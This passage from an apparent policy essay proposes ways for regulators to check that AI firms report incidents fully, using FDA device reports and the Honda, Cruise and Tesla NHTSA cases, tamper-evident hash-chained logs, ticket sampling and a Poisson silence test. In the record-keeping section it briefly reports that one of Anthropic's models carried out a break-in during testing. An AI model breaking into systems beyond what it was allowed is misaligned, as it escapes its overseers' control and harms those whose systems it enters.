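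That is an increase from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per use didn't change. Publicity, lawsuits or several reports about one operation could also have raised the count. The reports don't establish whether the AI played any part in the injuries, or even whether TruDi gave the surgeons a wrong position. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it to the injuries.

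Both stroke patients have sued, and one suit argues that the device was safer before AI was added. Reuters could not verify their claims, partly because a court order keeps the supporting records from the public. To test the claims, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version and settings in each case, and the recorded position of the instruments. Testing the system with the AI features on and off could then show whether the features made it less accurate.

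Reuters also counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may include broken cables and other ordinary faults, so the total is a poor measure of harm from AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites a smaller analysis of 266 reports, in which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. These percentages are shares of reports, so they don't show how many patients the devices harmed.

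### From a signal to a finding

A high ratio or a cluster of similar reports is a signal, which means only that someone should investigate. Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before makers file their reports. That would make the reports' labels more accurate but delay the warnings. An AI register should instead follow NHTSA, which requires companies to report alleged crashes before anyone has verified them, while the evidence is fresh.

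The investigation should begin with the logs the firm locked when it received the report number. Investigators can use them to confirm the user's account or to clear the product, for example by showing that the user edited the screenshot.

Next, investigators should try to reproduce the failure. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so they need to run the conversation many times on the version that was in use, with the same settings. Firms therefore have to keep old versions in working order. Even if the dangerous answer appears in none of 100 runs, it could still occur in up to about 3% of similar conversations, or 30,000 in a million.

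The firm's engineers will usually understand the system best, but they shouldn't make the final decision on whether it failed. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and told Reuters that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. The company may be right, but outsiders can't check unless an independent investigator gets access to the recordings.

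Investigators have to look beyond the reports to learn how common a confirmed fault is. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises an editorial that calls for active surveillance of medical devices, which means searching routine health records for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. For a chatbot, investigators could draw a random sample of conversations on the same subject as the reports, remove the personal details and calculate the rate at which the fault appears.

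Suppose that logs survive for 30 of the 40 self-harm reports about chatbot A. In 12 of these logs the chatbot discouraged the user from seeking help, and 11 of the 12 involved a version released in March. Investigators replay each of the 12 conversations 100 times on the March version and 100 times on the previous one. The March version repeats the behaviour in 216 of 1,200 runs (18%), and the previous version in 24 (2%). That would establish a fault in the March version, although the corrected ratio of 1.4 was too weak to establish anything. To find out whether the fault contributed to a particular person's injury, investigators would still need to know what that person did after reading the answer and what else was going wrong at the time.

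## Checking that firms report fully and on time

A duty to report doesn't ensure that reports arrive on time, even in an industry with decades of practice. US makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date each maker said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

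| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the maker gave no valid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were late by the makers' own dates. BMJ Group says more than 1.2 million missed the deadline, but that figure includes the reports without valid dates. Makers filed about 7% of death reports and 14% of malfunction reports late, so they seem to have reported the worst events more promptly. However, among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices.

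Even the 71% may be too high. Makers have only five working days to report the most urgent events, and MedTech Dive notes that the FDA's database doesn't show which reports fall under that limit. A maker can also make a late report appear on time by entering a later date.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*. BD, one of the makers with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that it found the unreported events when it reviewed two million service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that the reports did not come from delayed customer complaints. If so, some of the lateness is a sign that inspection works. Everhart and colleagues could count only reports that eventually arrived, so a maker that never reviewed its service records would appear more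 punctual than BD.

### What exposed Honda, Cruise and Tesla

**Honda.** Since 2003, carmakers have had to send NHTSA quarterly early-warning reports that include claims of death and injury. Honda failed to report 1,729 such claims between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. It reported 1,114, about 39% of the total, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*.

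The causes were mostly mundane. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company, Honda acknowledged that it had failed to enter the date of some claims properly, so its system never reported them. Coding faults kept other claims from being reported. Honda had also interpreted "notice" to exclude certain documents from third parties. Yet in its *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014), Honda said it had set up the system intending it to report all written claims involving death.

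According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine*, two NHTSA employees noticed in late 2011 or early 2012 that about half a dozen deaths and injuries in Honda's reports on a Takata airbag recall were missing from its early-warning reports. Honda acknowledges in its *Questions and Answers* (2014) that in 2011 one of its own employees had noticed the problem with dates. But the company did not commission an outside audit until September 2014, and it briefed NHTSA on the findings that October. In January 2015 it paid two penalties of $35 million, each the legal maximum.

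On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging, both then and in its ten-day report. It first described the dragging in an updated report on November 3.

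NHTSA could detect the omission because it had a video of the whole event. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company had given the agency the video before it filed the first report. California's motor-vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

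In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to regularly report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. It paid another $112,500 to California's utilities commission. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

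NHTSA found Tesla's late reports by comparing crash dates with report dates. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes, although most had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 of these reports, many of which had arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

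Comparing dates can't reveal crashes that a company never reports, so NHTSA also asked about those. In the first version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent in September, NHTSA told Tesla to list every reportable crash that it knew of from customers' claims and had not reported. Two weeks later NHTSA sent a new version that replaced this demand with questions about how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data did not confirm, and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. NHTSA had found that crash in a newspaper article, and Tesla had blamed it on a drunk driver.

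Tesla began answering on November 21, 2025, the day the answers were due. It asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers confidential "in perpetuity", just as it redacts crash narratives. By early December 2026, NHTSA had apparently neither closed the inquiry nor imposed a penalty, so the public still cannot tell whether Tesla has reported all its older crashes.

### Step 1: compare the firm's reports with other records

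The cheapest check, as Honda's case shows, is to compare what a firm tells one office with what it says elsewhere. An AI firm may describe the same failure in a recall notice, a data-breach notice, a statement to investors and a letter to a customer. Staff can compare these accounts without the firm's cooperation.

Next come records that other people keep:

- Outside reports to the register. The register has already sent these to the firm, so they mainly test whether it answers.
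- Court filings and arbitration claims, which usually name the product and the date.
- Insurance claims. Liability policies commonly require prompt notice of a claim, so a firm that hides an incident from its insurer may have to pay for the harm itself.
- Hospital and poison-control records. These work well for medical devices but poorly for chatbots, unless staff ask patients what they used.

Even heavily redacted records can be matched to crashes, as Electrek showed with Tesla's crash reports. Electrek starts with the company's reports and looks for the crashes, but a regulator checking for missing reports should start with the harm and look for the company's report.

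Suppose a regulator confirms 60 reportable incidents from court, insurance and hospital records, and finds that the firm reported 45 of them, or 75%. If the firm filed 300 reports in total, capture-recapture gives an estimate of 400 incidents (300 ÷ 0.75), 100 of them unreported. The true number is probably higher, because incidents that lead to a lawsuit are hard for a firm to overlook.

A mismatch is a reason to ask questions. In another inquiry, into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, NHTSA had 62 complaints and four media reports but only 14 reports from the company. Tesla may have followed the reporting rules, since they don't require a report when a car runs a red light without crashing. The regulator should also ask the firm for a complete list before revealing which cases it has found. Otherwise the firm can add those cases to its list and leave out any the regulator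 hasn't found.

### Step 2: require logs that reveal tampering

Matching can show that an incident is missing, but finding out what happened usually requires the firm's logs. A firm could edit or delete them before an inspector arrives. Software can make this detectable with a chain of hashes, the short codes computed from a piece of text:

1. The system computes a hash of each conversation, safety alert or support ticket as it arrives.
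2. It combines that hash with the code for the previous entry to produce a new code.
3. Every night, the firm sends the latest code to the register.

Each code depends on all the entries before it. If the firm later removes the 40th of 100 entries, every code from the 40th onwards changes, and the last one no longer matches the code the register received. The register never receives the conversations. The firm can still delete a conversation for privacy reasons, because the chain uses only its hash.

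The chain doesn't reveal events that the firm never logged, so inspectors should compare the number of entries with an independent measure of use, such as billing records. Firms should also keep a list of failures in the logging system. NHTSA asked Tesla for a chronology of every outage since August 2021 that might have affected its crash reports.

The law has to say how long firms must keep records. In August, Anthropic found a break-in that one of its models had carried out in January. It would have missed the break-in if it had deleted its test logs after six months. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Five years is reasonable for tickets, alerts and investigation files but too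 long for everyone's private conversations. Firms should keep the text of a conversation only when a report, complaint or alert refers to it.

### Step 3: read a random sample of internal tickets

A support ticket may describe an incident that nobody recognised as one. BD's account suggests that service records can contain many such tickets. Few regulators could read two million records, but a regulator can read a sample, provided it chooses the tickets itself from the complete numbered list.

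A simple random sample is a poor way to find rare incidents. If an inspector reads 300 randomly chosen tickets and finds no unreported incident, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the tickets contain one. A system with a million tickets could still have almost 10,000 unreported incidents.

A better method is to search first for tickets that are likely to describe incidents. Suppose 5,000 of the million tickets contain words such as "hospital", "police", "lawyer" or "died". The inspector reads 300 of these at random and finds 24 unreported incidents, or 8%. The best estimate for all 5,000 is 400 unreported incidents, with a likely range of about 270 to 580. The inspector should also read a few hundred of the other tickets, because a user who was unfairly refused a loan may not use any of the search words.

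A firm that finds old incidents during such a review will file many late reports at once. The register should label these reports separately and treat the firm more leniently than one that knew about incidents and didn't report them. Otherwise, the next firm will see BD near the top of the late list and conclude that it is better not to look for old incidents.

### Step 4: audit the reporting system every year

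Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits fit the approach that Singer, Bateman and colleagues call "trust but verify", in which firms design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the disclosures. The audits will help a public register only if they test how firms report incidents as well as how they plan for safety.

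An auditor can test whether complaints reach the team that files incident reports by sending 50 invented ones through the firm's ordinary support channels. The regulator holds a sealed list identifying them. If only 35 reach the team, the auditor knows that 15 were lost and can trace where. A few of the complaints should have a blank date or come from someone other than the customer. This test would probably have found the faults in Honda's system within weeks. The firm must withdraw the invented cases before they reach the public register.

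The firm usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Honda hired the law firm that did its 2014 audit. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the firm, or at least bar an auditor from serving the same firm for more than a few years.

Honda's settlement is a useful model for publishing audits. It required two further outside audits and made both reports public. Honda also gave up the right to withhold any part of them as confidential business information or as legally privileged. If AI laws don't include a similar term, the public may learn only that an audit took place.

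### Step 5: make an officer sign

Every quarter, a named senior officer should sign a statement that the firm's reports are complete. US law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002. NHTSA can also demand sworn answers. In September 2026 it ordered Tesla to show under oath that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, meets federal safety standards (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). That order concerns the car's design, but a law could require sworn answers about incident reports too.

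The wording needs care. Cruise's first report described a real crash and left out its worst part, so a promise that every statement is true would be too weak. An officer might sign this instead:

> I asked the people in charge of complaints, safety alerts, legal claims and insurance which incidents they knew of. After that search, I believe we have reported every incident the law required us to report this quarter, and that no report leaves out a fact that would change a reader's understanding of what happened. We have not fully searched these sources: ____.

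The last sentence adapts a question NHTSA asked Tesla in October 2025. It lets an officer admit a gap, and makes it harder for a dishonest one to claim later that nobody had thought to check the support desk.

Requiring an executive to sign a firm's reports works mainly by giving that person a strong reason to ask for the results of the other checks first. Signing alone does not uncover unreported incidents. A Honda executive who trusted the company's software could have signed in good faith every quarter for 11 years.

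### Testing a suspicious silence

A regulator can also look for firms that report too little. Suppose comparable firms report five incidents per million users a month. A firm with two million users should then report about ten a month. If it reports none, the regulator can calculate how likely that is to be chance.

Imagine dividing the month into 10,000 short intervals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident. On average, ten incidents will occur. The chance of none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 1 in 22,000. In general:

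chance of no reports = e^(−expected number)

where e is about 2.718. This is the Poisson distribution, and it assumes that incidents occur independently and that the firm's true rate is the same as everyone else's.

The second assumption is doubtful, because honest firms sell different products to different people. The last column below lets their true rates vary widely around the average of five, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. (It uses a gamma distribution, a common choice for this purpose.)

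| Users | Expected reports in a month | Chance of none if all firms have the same rate | Chance of none if rates vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 37% | 44% |
| 600,000 | 3 | 5% | 16% |
| 1 million | 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 2 million | 10 | 0.0045% | 2.8% |

For the firm with two million users, the chance rises from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 36, which still justifies a phone call but not an accusation. For a small firm, one silent month means almost nothing, so the regulator should add up its reports over several months. The regulator should also expect some false alarms, because among 100 firms that each expect three reports a month, about five will be silent in any given month by chance, even if they all have the same rate.

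Nor is 1 in 22,000 the chance that the firm is innocent. Suppose that, of 100 firms with two million users, five hide all their incidents and two have nothing to report for some good reason. Seven firms will be silent, and two of the seven will be innocent. Ordinary explanations are therefore much more likely than luck to clear a large silent firm, and the regulator should rule them out first:

| Innocent explanation | How to check it |
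|---|---|
| The firm counts dormant accounts as users | Compare incidents per conversation |
| The product does low-risk work, such as formatting text | Compare it only with similar products |
| A parent company or a deployer filed the reports | Search the register by product and model |
| The deadline for reporting has not passed | Wait, then count by the date of the incident |
| The service was closed for part of the month | Ask for daily conversation totals |
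| The reporting software failed | Send a test complaint |
| The product is safer | Look at outside reports and a sample of tickets |

If a software failure kept a firm from filing reports, the firm may not have concealed anything, but it still has to file them. When a firm reports few incidents, outside reports are the best way to tell whether its product is safe or the firm is underreporting. If users, doctors and relatives also report few incidents per conversation, the product may be safer. If they report as many as they do for rival products, the firm needs to explain why it reported so few.

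The test has two weaknesses that no calculation can fix. It compares firms with one another, so if the whole industry hides half its incidents, a firm that does the same will look normal. A firm that knows about the test can also pass it by sending in a few trivial reports. If ten reports are expected in a month, three or fewer would occur by chance only about once in 97 months, but six or fewer would occur about once in eight. A firm could therefore report six minor incidents and hide the four worst without attracting attention. To make this harder, the regulator should run the test separately for deaths and injuries wherever the numbers are large enough.

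### What ten staff should check first

California's expert group warned that governments might lack the resources to monitor incident reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). A regulator with ten staff can't carry out every check on every firm, so it should automate as much as possible. Software can reject forms without valid dates, calculate each delay, list the firms with the most late reports and run the silence test overnight. For medical devices, Everhart and colleagues recommended two of these measures, a compulsory notification date and a public list of late manufacturers.

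The staff should start with deaths and serious injuries that appear in outside reports or court filings but not in the firm's own reports. These will be the least common mismatches, and one confirmed case justifies asking to see the firm's logs. The firm should have ten days to explain each case. If it doesn't, the register should publish the case as unanswered, without waiting for anyone's decision. In the Honda case, more than two years passed between NHTSA first noticing missing claims and the audit that counted them.

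The next priority is the largest firms that fail the silence test, because they affect the most people and the test is most reliable for them. The staff should sample tickets at these firms and at a few others chosen at random, so that no firm can assume it won't be inspected. If each ticket takes ten minutes, a sample of 600 takes 100 hours. With another 200 hours for preparation and follow-up, each inspection takes 300 hours, so three people could inspect about 20 firms a year.

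Late reports of minor incidents can wait, because automatic daily fines can deal with most of them. Outside auditors can do the yearly audits at the firms' expense, and one staff member can repeat a small part of each auditor's work to check the results.
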